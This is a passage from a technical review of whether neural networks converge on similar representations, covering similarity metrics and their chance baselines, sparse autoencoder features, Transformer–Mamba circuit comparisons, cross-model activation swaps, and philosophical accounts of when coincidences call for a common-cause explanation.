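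However, neighbour overlap uses only small neighbourhoods and ignores distances, and either property could explain why its trend survives. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) separates the two with a measure that ignores distances but covers the whole set of inputs. For each network, the measure connects all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length, which form a minimum spanning tree. The score for two networks is the share of links that their trees have in common. For unrelated networks, the expected share is 2/n, or about 0.002 with 1,024 inputs.

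On the same 204 pairs of models, the trees overlapped significantly in every case, and the calibrated overlap generally rose with model size. They then added a requirement that the linked inputs also lie at similar distances. If a link has length a in one network and b in the other, after rescaling, it counts as

exp(−|ln a − ln b|/t),

where a smaller t is stricter. With t = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one network counts for only 0.39. At t = 1, the neighbour and tree measures kept 86% and 83% of their original scores, and at t = 0.01 they kept less than 6%. Some fall is unavoidable, because the weights can only lower a score. The more informative result is that the rise with model size also flattened, for both measures.

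Ignoring distances therefore seems to matter more than looking at small neighbourhoods. But the spanning tree is also partly local. It always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join nearest neighbours. This overlap probably explains some of the high correlation (0.968) between the two measures. A score based only on the remaining links would better test whether models agree beyond small neighbourhoods.

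### Transformers and state-space models

All 29 models in these comparisons of pictures and captions are Transformers. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compares Transformers with Mamba, a different architecture, using models of the same size with the same tokenizer, mainly Pythia and Mamba at 1.4 billion parameters.

The overall arrangements differ greatly. In the Transformers, a single direction accounts for much of the variation between tokens, the pieces of text a model reads. In the Mamba models, the variation is spread far more evenly across directions. The type of layer may explain this difference. In Jamba2, a hybrid that contains both attention and Mamba layers, the dominant direction grows stronger after each attention layer and fades over the Mamba layers that follow.

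Neighbourhoods match much better. Among 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, many of a token's ten nearest neighbours were the same in layers at similar depths in the two architectures, where chance would give an overlap of about 0.001. Pythia's neighbourhoods resembled Mamba's by 5,000 training steps, about 4% of the total, while its overall arrangement did not settle until about 25%.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also report that the two architectures agree more within a topic than across general text. For sentences that all express one kind of fact, such as people's occupations, the average CKA of the best-matching layers was 0.78, compared with 0.52 for general text. Inflation from width is a serious concern here, because both models have 2,048 neurons per layer and the general text supplied about 10,000 tokens. The formula for pure noise gives a baseline of 0.17 for the general text. If a single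 topic supplied 1,000 examples, its baseline would be 0.67. The true baselines are probably lower, especially for the uneven Transformer vectors, but a smaller sample could raise the score within a topic even if the models agreed no more there than on general text.

They did check that the scores varied by less than 1% on average across new random samples. This check can detect random variation but not a constant error. A permutation test would show whether there is such an error, but they don't report one. The result for neighbourhoods is more reliable because its chance level is so low.

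### What shuffling leaves uncontrolled

The permutation test compares the measured similarity of two networks with the similarity expected if their inputs did not correspond. Any two systems that preserve some information about the same inputs can pass this test, whether or not training has made them alike.

Suppose that 1,024 inputs fall into 16 groups of 64, such as birds, buildings and maps. Two networks keep the groups apart but arrange the members of each group in unrelated ways. In each network, a bird's ten nearest neighbours are then a random ten of the other 63 birds, so the expected overlap is 10/63, or 0.16. This is as high as the best scores that Huh and colleagues obtained, and far above the threshold from ordinary shuffling, even though the networks share only the division into 16 groups. A score of 0.16 therefore need not reflect any detailed agreement, although nobody has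 shown that the Wikipedia pictures divide up in this way.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* acknowledges that its guarantees hold only if the inputs are interchangeable, and it recommends shuffling within groups when the inputs are grouped. In the example, that would put the threshold near 0.16 and the calibrated score near zero. But the researcher has to know the relevant groups in advance. In the comparison of Transformers with Mamba models, one possible grouping is by token. If both models place all occurrences of "bank" close together, their neighbourhoods will overlap even if they treat the surrounding sentences quite differently.

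Untrained networks offer another check. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found that structure in the inputs can give even random networks high similarity scores. If two pictures are nearly identical pixel by pixel, most networks will give them similar vectors, trained or not. The permutation test doesn't remove this effect. It reduced the score of unrelated random networks to zero in one simulation, but the inputs were random noise.

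Scores also depend on how familiar the test inputs are. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, on common English words. The models' representations were more similar for frequent words than for rarer ones. The pattern fits an error inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the error. Two studies of the same models could therefore correctly report different scores because one used more common words.

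### Agreement that the measures miss

Measurement can also hide similarity. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each neuron helps represent several features, which researchers call superposition. This works when few features are active at once, so that they seldom interfere with each other. Two networks may distribute the same features over their neurons differently, in which case comparing individual neurons will underestimate how much the networks share.

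Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate how much the matching score between two networks falls when neurons combine features. Suppose every neuron in one network responds to a single feature, while every neuron in another adds up three features with equal weights. If the features are uncorrelated, even the best-matched neurons have a correlation of only 1/√3, or about 0.58. With m features per neuron, it is 1/√m. The score also falls when both networks combine features in pairs but choose different pairs. If one neuron responds to features 1 and 2 and its best match responds to features 2 and 3, their correlation is 0.5, even though both networks may represent all three features perfectly.

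They then checked whether training produces such mismatches. They trained pairs of small networks to compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, changing only the random seed within each pair. The features that both networks represented were spread over the neurons in different ways, and for almost every neuron the best match in the other network was below 0.5. Next, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and compared the autoencoders' features instead of the neurons. With 32 neurons, where both networks represented nearly all 64 features, the score rose close to 1. With 8 neurons it fell, probably because the two networks had kept different features.

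The true features are known in this experiment, but not in real networks. When Longon and colleagues repeated the procedure on image networks that differed only in their random seed, the scores for deep layers rose again, as they would if the original scores had hidden some agreement. Bangachev and colleagues found that autoencoder features usually agreed better between models than the original vectors did. Even without an autoencoder, subtracting each model's average vector and scaling all vectors to the same length consistently raised the agreement between models.

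### Errors of sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder can reveal hidden agreement between networks only if its features belong to the network, and they may not always do so. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and the same text with different random seeds. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The instability varied with the autoencoder's design, but it appeared in three language models. If a feature found in one model is missing from another model's autoencoder, that is therefore weak evidence that the other model lacks it, because a second autoencoder trained on the first model might have missed it too.

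Measurements can also show similarity that the networks did not learn. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Transformers with random weights. The resulting features were about as interpretable as those from trained Transformers, according to an automated test of how well a description predicts when a feature is active. An untrained network's activity still reflects its input text, and an autoencoder can pick up regularities in that text. Two models' dictionaries might therefore both contain a feature for French words because both models processed French text, rather than because both learned to represent it.

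Measuring both errors, which is possible, makes a raw percentage of matching features easier to interpret. Suppose that 25% of the features in a Transformer's dictionary have a counterpart in a Mamba model's dictionary. If two dictionaries for the same Transformer share only 30% of their features, then 25% is close to the most the method could have found. If dictionaries for untrained versions of the two models share 20%, most of the match has nothing to do with what the models learned.

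## Whether similar representations do the same work

Even a similarity score that stays high after calibration describes only patterns of activity. Two networks with a high score may still compute differently, because the later layers of one or both may not use whatever makes the patterns similar, or may use it in different ways.

A network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions shows why. It turns an input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x and then into an output y = W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are arrays of weights. A second network with the same W₁ but a different W₂ has the same hidden vectors, so every similarity measure gives a perfect score, but its outputs can be quite different. Two networks can also have different hidden vectors and the same outputs, because a later layer can undo a linear map that has distorted the hidden vectors. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and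 Chang, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe that similar representations and similar outputs do not always occur together in deep linear networks.

Training may rarely produce such extreme cases, so how often similar representations serve the same function is an empirical question. Answering it usually requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes part of a network's activity and measures the effect on the output.

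### Matched features in Transformers and Mamba models

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a Transformer, with Mamba-130M. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of English text. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24, and ran a million tokens of web text through both models. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity correlated most strongly with it.

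These best matches had an average correlation of 0.74. The same procedure gave 0.76 for a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 for a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia. By this measure, changing the architecture lowers the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed. Matches also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's sixth layer usually matched one around Mamba's twelfth.

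The comparison has good upper reference points but no suitable lower one. Each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidate matches, and the best of so many will correlate somewhat by chance. The closest matches were mostly features for single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Since autoencoders find interpretable features even in untrained networks, some of these matches may not depend on training. For features with more complex themes, the correlations mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that such features share a theme but differ in how strongly they respond to particular examples.

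Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature of a smaller Pythia model. For each pair of features, they took the tokens that activate at least one of the two and calculated the share that activate both. They called a pair aligned if this share exceeded 0.35, a cutoff chosen after seeing that the best matches ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. Even for the best-matched pair, more than half of these tokens activated only one of the two features. Two unrelated features would pass the cutoff by chance if each were active on slightly more than half of the text, and the paper has no baseline to rule this out.

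### The induction circuit

Wang and colleagues also examined how the two models process repeated text. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction circuit raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. In a Transformer, this circuit consists mainly of two attention heads, each of which is one of the separate attention calculations within a layer. The earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Lovelace" also records that "Ada" came before. When "Ada" returns, the later head finds that position and copies "Lovelace" from it.

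Mamba has no attention heads, so the researchers used path patching to look for the responsible components. They ran the model on a text with the repeated name and on a copy with a different surname in the first pair. They inserted one component's activity from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the score for the correct surname fell. Replacing the running state in layer 17 lowered the score most. The two names reached this state through a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few tokens before it.

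Both models therefore store a token together with the one before it, and retrieve the later token when the earlier one appears again. They differ in timing as well as in the components they use. Mamba writes "Lovelace" into its state only at the next position, one token later than necessary. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. They saw the same preference in a second task and don't know why it arises.

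The general description of the circuit transfers from one model to the other, but because of this difference, blocking only the state update at the position of "Lovelace" would leave Mamba's circuit largely intact. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of the circuits is qualitative.

Two Transformers can differ more than this. Sun and Toneva tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models of all sizes. Sun and Toneva's measure of shared interpretation averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

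One method tests whether two models share an algorithm by comparing similarity scores, rather than relying on a single score for the pair. It checks whether one model is more similar to the other model or to a variant of itself with the same circuit. If the two models share an algorithm, the other model should be closer about as often as the variant is. Similarity can therefore be evidence of a shared algorithm, provided that we know how much similarity to expect between networks that certainly share one.

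### Similar activity with different functions

Other work on Mamba suggests that the two architectures use similar activity differently. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares Mamba-130M with GPT-2 Small. It reports an activation similarity of 0.78, a functional similarity of 0.23, and transfer of only 5% of features between the architectures. These figures appear in one paragraph of an appendix, and the paper's list of evaluation metrics defines neither kind of similarity. The two models were also trained on different text, so the gap may not be due to architecture.

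In a somewhat more informative experiment from the same paper, Mohan and colleagues disabled directions in each model that they associated with factual knowledge, then tested nine kinds of fact, such as capitals and record labels. Mamba's predictions got worse for all nine, while GPT-2's improved for seven. They infer that Mamba concentrates its knowledge in fewer directions. But they chose the directions partly for their link to the step that updates Mamba's state. GPT-2 has no such step, so the parts they disabled in the two models may not be comparable.

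*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) suggests that differences between models might arise late in the network. It compares four Transformers and Mamba. Three-quarters of the way through the layers, nearest-neighbour similarity was almost as high for pairs that included Mamba as for pairs of Transformers, with gaps of 0.014 and 0.004 on two sets of test inputs. At the final layer, pairs with Mamba scored 0.230 on one set and 0.306 on the other, compared with 0.388 and 0.474 for pairs of Transformers. Three of the Transformers rearrange their representations substantially as they enter the last layer, partly in the same way, while Mamba changes much less. Since the last layer feeds directly into the prediction, the models may be turning similar representations into output differently. Only an intervention could confirm this, because these results are still similarity scores.

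### Rival algorithms for the same arithmetic

Small networks that learn arithmetic allow a cleaner test because researchers can try to describe the whole computation. According to Chughtai and colleagues, a network that adds modulo 113 places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks with circular arrangements use a different method. They average the two points:

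½[(cos α, sin α) + (cos β, sin β)] = cos((α − β)/2) · (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2)),

where α and β are the angles of the two numbers. The direction of the midpoint depends on the sum of the angles, so the rest of the network can work out the answer from it. The distance of the midpoint from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

With frequency 1, the midpoint of 10 and 20 is 0.96 of the radius from the circle's center. The numbers 10 and 66 are on nearly opposite sides, so their midpoint is only 0.01 of the radius from the center, and its direction is hard to read. Adding a second frequency solves this problem, because with frequency 2 the numbers 10 and 66 are close together and their midpoint lies almost on the circle.

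Two networks that use the same frequencies can therefore represent the numbers identically, with perfect scores on every measure, while one adds angles and the other averages points. The clock networks with frequencies 1 and 5 were the opposite case, since they used the same algorithm but scored zero. The adding and averaging networks can be told apart by their behaviour, because only the averaging network's confidence depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues found both patterns, and networks whose attention always gave the two numbers equal weight tended to average.

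A second dispute concerns networks that combine reorderings of several objects. Chughtai and colleagues had proposed that these networks multiply matrices, which generalise the clock's rotations. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the cases of five and six objects and concluded that the networks instead sort the reorderings into blocks called cosets. For example, all reorderings that move the first object to third place form one coset. If a network identifies which cosets contain the answer, it can find the one reordering that lies in all of them.

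The dispute is hard to settle because both accounts fit much of the same activity. Chughtai and colleagues' account uses matrices, and a signal that marks whether a reordering moves the first object to third place equals a constant plus a weighted sum of entries from one of them. Their finding that such matrices explain most of a network's output is therefore also compatible with the coset account.

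Later work has tried to combine the accounts. In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) gave a description based on both matrices and cosets, and used it to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of many, but not all, of their networks. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that seemingly different solutions to modular addition carry out the same abstract procedure, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to an approximate coset.

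As with the sorting procedures, whether adding angles and averaging points count as the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. Only the more detailed description lets us predict which pairs of numbers will produce low-confidence answers in a network that averages points.

### Agreement before and after the answer

Nobody can yet describe a large language model's whole computation in this way, so Usama and Chang looked for indirect signs of whether models with similar representations also reason alike. They gave 800 problems in school mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions to 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activity at the last token of each problem and compared this activity between pairs of the 14 smaller models, mainly with centered kernel alignment (CKA).

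Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode problems similarly but produce answers differently.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the size of the drop suggests. For 800 inputs and layers of 4,096 neurons, a common width for models of this size, the formula for pure noise gives a CKA of about 0.84. The true baseline is probably lower, but the paper reports raw scores. Untrained models also scored higher (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so the score of 0.875 in the early layers may not reflect anything the models learned. It is also unclear whether agreement falls with depth. The same paper reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, and *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*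 reports that overall agreement was highest at the final layer.

Usama and Chang also found more agreement on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830). If the models were similar because they had found the same solution, we would expect the opposite. But the result depends on the subject:

| Problems | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
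| Science | +0.110 |
| Popular misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Common sense | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |
| All four together | +0.067 |

The four separate differences average only 0.02, so some of the overall difference may come from the mix of subjects among the hard and easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is an exception because it allows few correct methods, which forces successful models to work alike. They say they formed this explanation after seeing the results and that it needs independent testing.

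They also trained a linear probe to predict from one model's activity whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the directions the probe relied on, 1.5% of the answers changed, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. They conclude that the models share information about correctness but make almost no use of it.

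That may be true of information about correctness but not of the rest of the representation. A probe of this kind could be detecting how difficult a problem looks, and a model can give the same answer without that information. A researcher would have to change the shared information about a problem's content to find out whether models use it.

### Moving a state from one model to another

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, did this for simple facts. A language model that reads "The capital of Germany is" will normally continue with "Berlin". They replaced part of its activity with activity from another model and checked whether the answer changed to "Paris". The procedure has four steps:

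1. Give the donor model a prompt about France and record its vector at the word "France", in one of the early to middle layers.
2. Rotate and scale this vector to fit the recipient model.
3. While the recipient reads the prompt about Germany, put the converted vector in place of its own vector at "Germany".
4. Let the recipient's later layers finish the calculation and record the answer.

For a donor vector z, the converted vector is

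μ_B + sR(z − μ_A),

where μ_A and μ_B are the donor's and recipient's average vectors, R is the rotation that the Procrustes calculation gives, and s is a single number that matches the overall spread. Cheng and colleagues fitted R and s on fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall. They tested the result on facts about other subjects, so the conversion could not simply have memorised the test cases. In all, they used 8,800 facts of 16 kinds, such as capitals and authors, and 20 pairs of models.

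Across the pairs, the recipient gave the donor's answer in a median of 41% of cases, with a range of 34% to 46%. Random rotations and other controls never exceeded 2.2%. The recipient's own vector for "France" produced "Paris" in only 55% of cases, perhaps because the model had already passed information about Germany to other positions. So a donor's vector worked about three-quarters as well as the recipient's own.

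The simplicity of the conversion makes this strong evidence. A flexible conversion might perform some of the computation meant for the recipient network, for instance by learning to turn a vague signal into a clear one. A rotation has very little room to do this because it preserves all distances and angles. A more flexible conversion, a small trained network, did better than the rotation in only one of the 20 pairs. It did worse in 11 and was not significantly different in the other eight.

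The conversions can also be chained. Converting from model A to B and then to C kept a median of 99% of the accuracy of converting directly from A to C, as we would expect if the models shared one arrangement. Reducing each model's vectors to their 256 main directions kept 74%. In a further test, a recipient given donor vectors recalled 18% of the facts that it stored but failed to recall with its own vectors.

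The experiment moves a representation of the subject, "France", from one model to another. Cheng and colleagues describe recall as a lookup, in which earlier layers build a key and later layers use it to retrieve a value from the weights. Here the recipient uses the other model's key to retrieve "Paris" from its own weights. This shows that the keys are interchangeable, but the two models may still retrieve the value by different steps.

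The twelve models come from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek, Falcon, Granite and GLM families and range from 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The result holds across companies and sizes, but all twelve models are Transformers, so we can't tell from this result whether a Transformer's keys would work in a different architecture.

### Joining a Transformer to a recurrent model

In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined a Transformer from the Pythia series to RWKV, a recurrent language model with a fixed-size state. The combined model runs the first layers of one, converts the resulting vectors once, and runs the remaining layers of the other, with both models' weights unchanged. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this technique, called model stitching, to test whether the layers of different image networks were equivalent.

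A trained network called an adapter does the conversion here. It encodes each model's vectors into a common space and then decodes them, and its training penalises errors in the decoded vectors and distance between the two models' encodings of the same token. The training does not measure whether the combined model answers correctly, which limits how closely the adapter can fit the test questions, but the adapter is still much more flexible than a rotation.

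A model combining Pythia's first 5 layers with RWKV's last 27 didn't differ significantly from RWKV alone in accuracy on multiple-choice questions. RWKV's later layers can evidently work with a Transformer's early representations. But no combination matched Pythia alone, and the combined models became much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, which was unlike the adapter's training text.

Kotama and colleagues chose an easy case. The two models have the same tokenizer, number of layers and width. Both were trained on the Pile, and their later instruction tuning drew on some of the same collections. The result is evidence that representations can be partly interchangeable across architectures under favourable conditions. Kotama and colleagues say it doesn't show a general meaning space common to the two models.

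### Use and origin

A successful swap is better evidence of shared function than a similarity score, because the inserted vector changes what the recipient does. It shows that the recipient can use the donor's representation in place of its own for the task tested, but not that it can do so for other tasks. For example, vectors that carry the identity of a country may fail to carry the steps of an argument.

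The test also can't show why the representations are interchangeable. Suppose someone copies a language model, rotates all the vectors that pass between its layers, and adjusts the weights to compensate. The copy gives the same answers as the original, and with the right rotation, vectors from either model work in the other as well as its own do. Two models that had independently learned the same arrangement from entirely different texts would give the same result, because the test uses only the finished models' activity.

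Cheng and colleagues found that pairs of models from the same family, which usually share more of their training recipe, averaged 42%, while pairs from different families averaged 40%. A common family recipe therefore seems to make little difference. But models from different companies can still share much of their training text, and ruling out its influence would require models known to have learned from different texts.

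## When a convergence calls for an explanation

A similarity between networks can be real, and the networks can depend on it, even if nothing in particular caused it. Two colleagues may share a birthday, for example, usually by coincidence. Researchers who find the same feature in several networks tend to assume that something made the networks alike. To judge that assumption, we need some idea of when coincidence is no longer a reasonable explanation. Philosophers have discussed this question mainly in connection with dice, the laws of physics and mathematical knowledge.

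### Improbable facts and striking facts

Baras (2019), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, compares two ordinary-looking dice, each rolled ten times. One lands 1642346124 and the other 5555555555. If both dice are fair, each sequence has the same probability, about 1 in 60 million, but only the ten fives make us suspect something other than chance. So a fact doesn't call for an explanation just because it was improbable.

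The philosopher Paul Horwich suggested in 1982 that an improbable fact is surprising only if it also casts doubt on the assumptions that made it seem improbable, which happens when some rival assumption would make it likely. Ten fives would be likely if the die were weighted, so they make us doubt that it is fair. We can't think of a similar assumption that would make 1642346124 likely. Later philosophers adopted this as an account of strikingness, the supposed property that makes some facts call for an explanation.

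Baras finds two accounts in Horwich's proposal and objects to both. One is that a fact is striking because it casts doubt on our assumptions. Baras replies that we doubt the die is fair because ten fives seem too much of a coincidence, so the doubt can't be what makes them striking.

The other account is that a fact is striking because a competing hypothesis would make it likely. But we can always invent such a hypothesis. A demon that controls the die and is fond of 1642346124 would make that sequence certain. The rival must therefore have had some plausibility before anyone rolled the die, and once we add this condition, ordinary probability theory does all the work. Suppose that a hypothesis K had a probability of 0.01 beforehand, that it gives the result E a probability of 0.9, and that the overall probability of E was 0.01. By Bayes' theorem,

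P(K | E) = P(E | K) × P(K) / P(E) = 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 0.9.

The result raises the probability of K from 1% to 90%, and we can see why without calling the result striking.

The rival explanation doesn't have to be specific. In *A strike against a striking principle* (Baras, 2019), a coin lands alternately heads and tails for a hundred tosses. We may have no idea what could make a coin do this, but before the tosses we should have given some small probability to a mechanism of some kind, and we know from experience that mechanisms often produce simple patterns. A fair coin would produce this sequence with a probability of only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so even a very small initial probability of a mechanism is enough to make a mechanism the more likely explanation. Researchers who find a match between networks often have good reason to think that something caused it, without knowing what.

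### Whether such facts have anything in common

Baras went on to argue in a 2022 book that no single property unites the facts that seem to call for an explanation, and that we should give up the idea of strikingness. Although the usual examples are orderly, such as a run of fives or a correlation between two people's movements, a thrown stone that swerved at random would also call for an explanation. What seems striking depends on what we already know, and we know that stones don't normally move like that.

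In *Calling for Explanation*, a review of the book of the same name, Bhogal (2024) counts eleven accounts of strikingness that one chapter rejects. He doubts that this is enough to reject the concept itself, since by that standard we would have to drop most philosophical concepts. He also gives an example from physics. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has almost the same temperature in every direction, even in regions so far apart that no influence could have passed between them. Cosmologists weren't satisfied with a theory that could explain this uniformity only by assuming very particular initial conditions, although they would have accepted such an explanation for a random-looking pattern. Their dissatisfaction was a major motive for developing the theory of cosmic inflation.

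Baras would say that experience has taught us which patterns tend to have causes. Bhogal suspects this argument is circular, because scientists may have relied on judgments of strikingness to decide which past patterns had causes.

The dispute matters most where we have no relevant experience, as with the origin of universes. Neural networks are an easier case because researchers can train a thousand small networks and count how often a feature appears. Even if Bhogal is right that some matches are striking in themselves, we would still need such counts to know how strongly a match supports a shared cause.

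### The common cause principle

Hans Reichenbach proposed a more formal link between coincidence and cause in a book published in 1956, after his death. Two events A and B are positively correlated if they occur together more often than they would by chance:

p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B).

According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, if two events A and B are correlated, either one causes the other or both have an earlier common cause C. The common cause must account for the whole correlation, so that A and B are independent among the cases where C occurs and also among the cases where it doesn't.

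The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through Reichenbach's example of two actors who often eat at the same restaurant. The food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on others, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. When both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is about 88%, so the illnesses could still be a coincidence. The principle supports a common cause for the overall pattern, but does not establish that it was at work on any given night. Similarly, a general tendency of networks to share features may have a cause even if some of the individual matches are accidents.

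A correlation also requires a series of cases. Many English words that begin with "f" have Spanish counterparts that begin with "p", such as "fish" and "pez" or "father" and "padre". We can count how often this happens in a list of common words, and the correlation is evidence that the two languages descend from a common ancestor. The British and the Japanese both eat seafood fried in batter, and both dishes seem to go back to medieval Moorish cooking in Spain and Portugal, but this is a single similarity, not a correlation. The same is true of a single feature found in two networks. To test for a correlation between networks, a researcher would have to take a long list of features and count how many appear in both networks, in neither, and in only one.

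*Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (Sober, 2001) argues that the common cause principle is false. Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice are correlated because both have risen for centuries, but they presumably have no common cause. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* suggests repairing the principle by looking at how each quantity changes from one moment to the next. Given the earlier price and the earlier sea level, the later price is independent of the later sea level. Claims that networks grow more alike as they improve need a similar check. If similarity and ability have both risen over the years, they will be correlated even if they have no causal connection.

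Sober also uses evolutionary biology's distinction between homology, similarity inherited from a common ancestor, and homoplasy, similarity that arose separately, as with the wings of birds and bats. Networks might resemble each other because they learned from the same text, or because the same task favoured the same solution each time. Both are shared constraints, though only the first resembles common descent.

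### The argument for a shared constraint

The reasoning that leads from a match between networks to a cause can be set out as follows:

1. The networks are independent, apart from any shared constraint.
2. Without a shared constraint, they would be unlikely to share the feature.
3. Therefore, there is probably a shared constraint.

The argument also assumes that a shared constraint was not too implausible to begin with and would make the match likely. "Independent" means, as in Reichenbach's principle, that once we know whether the constraint is present, finding the feature in one network gives us no further evidence about whether the next one has it.

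An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on each premise. Suppose that five networks share a feature that each would have with probability 0.2 by chance and 0.9 under a shared constraint. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the five matches are with the constraint than without it, is

0.9⁵ / 0.2⁵ = 4.5⁵ ≈ 1,845.

We multiply the constraint's initial odds by this ratio to find how probable it now is. The table shows the results for a constraint that seemed unlikely at first and for one that seemed as likely as not.

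| Independent networks with the feature | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a constraint, if initially 1% | Probability of a constraint, if initially 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4% | 82% |
| 2 | 20 | 17% | 95% |
| 3 | 91 | 48% | 99% |
| 4 | 410 | 81% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 1,845 | 95% | 99.9% |

### Independence and shared ancestry

A study can include many more networks than independent cases. If three of the five networks had learned the feature from the outputs of a fourth, those four would count as one case and the fifth network as another. With two independent cases instead of five, the likelihood ratio would fall from about 1,845 to about 20, and the probability of a constraint would rise from 1% to only 17% instead of 95%. Networks whose training texts partly overlap fall between a single case and fully independent cases, and nobody has a reliable way to say where.

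*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that language models from different companies are clearly separate cases. The researchers gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, 25 of which they discuss in detail, and collected 50 answers per request from each. They used a separate model to turn every answer into a vector and calculated cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For pairs of different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

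Some models even used the same words. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81 as a pair. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page, though this is less surprising because both come from Alibaba.

The study compares models' outputs rather than their internal representations, but the possible explanations for the overlap are relevant to the argument. Jiang and colleagues mention data pipelines shared by companies and contamination by synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated. If one model acquires a habit by accident and its output spreads across the web or into other companies' training sets, several later models may pick up the habit. A researcher who counts each model as a separate case would then count one accident many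 times. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether this happened, and they leave open whether the cause is the original training text, later training on human preferences, memorisation, contamination or generalisation.

A match between networks with shared ancestry still isn't a coincidence. Their common training text is a shared constraint, so anyone who rejects the first premise on this ground has already accepted a version of the conclusion. But shared ancestry weakens the case for further conclusions, such as that the task or the world forces networks into one form, because it is a rival explanation for the match. Adding more models that learned from the same text doesn't weaken that explanation.

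### Features chosen after the fact

The calculation for five networks assumes that researchers chose the feature before looking for it. Often they instead search through many features and report those that recur. Wang and colleagues' dictionaries, for example, had 24,576 features per layer. If each feature in one dictionary had a 0.2 probability of appearing in any other network, about 39 of them would appear in four other networks by chance alone (24,576 × 0.2⁴). A report on one of those 39 would look the same as the example with a likelihood ratio of 1,845.

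Leaving out networks that lack the feature has a similar effect. Under the invented numbers, a network lacks the feature with probability 0.1 if there is a constraint and 0.8 if there isn't, so each such network divides the likelihood ratio by eight. Four of them would more than outweigh the evidence from the five matches.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* shows how selection can matter. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and twelve topics they had chosen before collecting any answers. Time was the topic on which individual models repeated themselves most, and it ranked third for repetition when the answers of all the models were pooled.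 Someone who saw only this topic would overestimate how alike the models are in general.

Researchers can answer this objection by choosing features in advance or by reporting the share of all candidates that match. If 0.16% of a dictionary's features would have matches in all four other networks by chance, and a study finds that 20% do, selective reporting can't explain the difference.

### The missing chance rate

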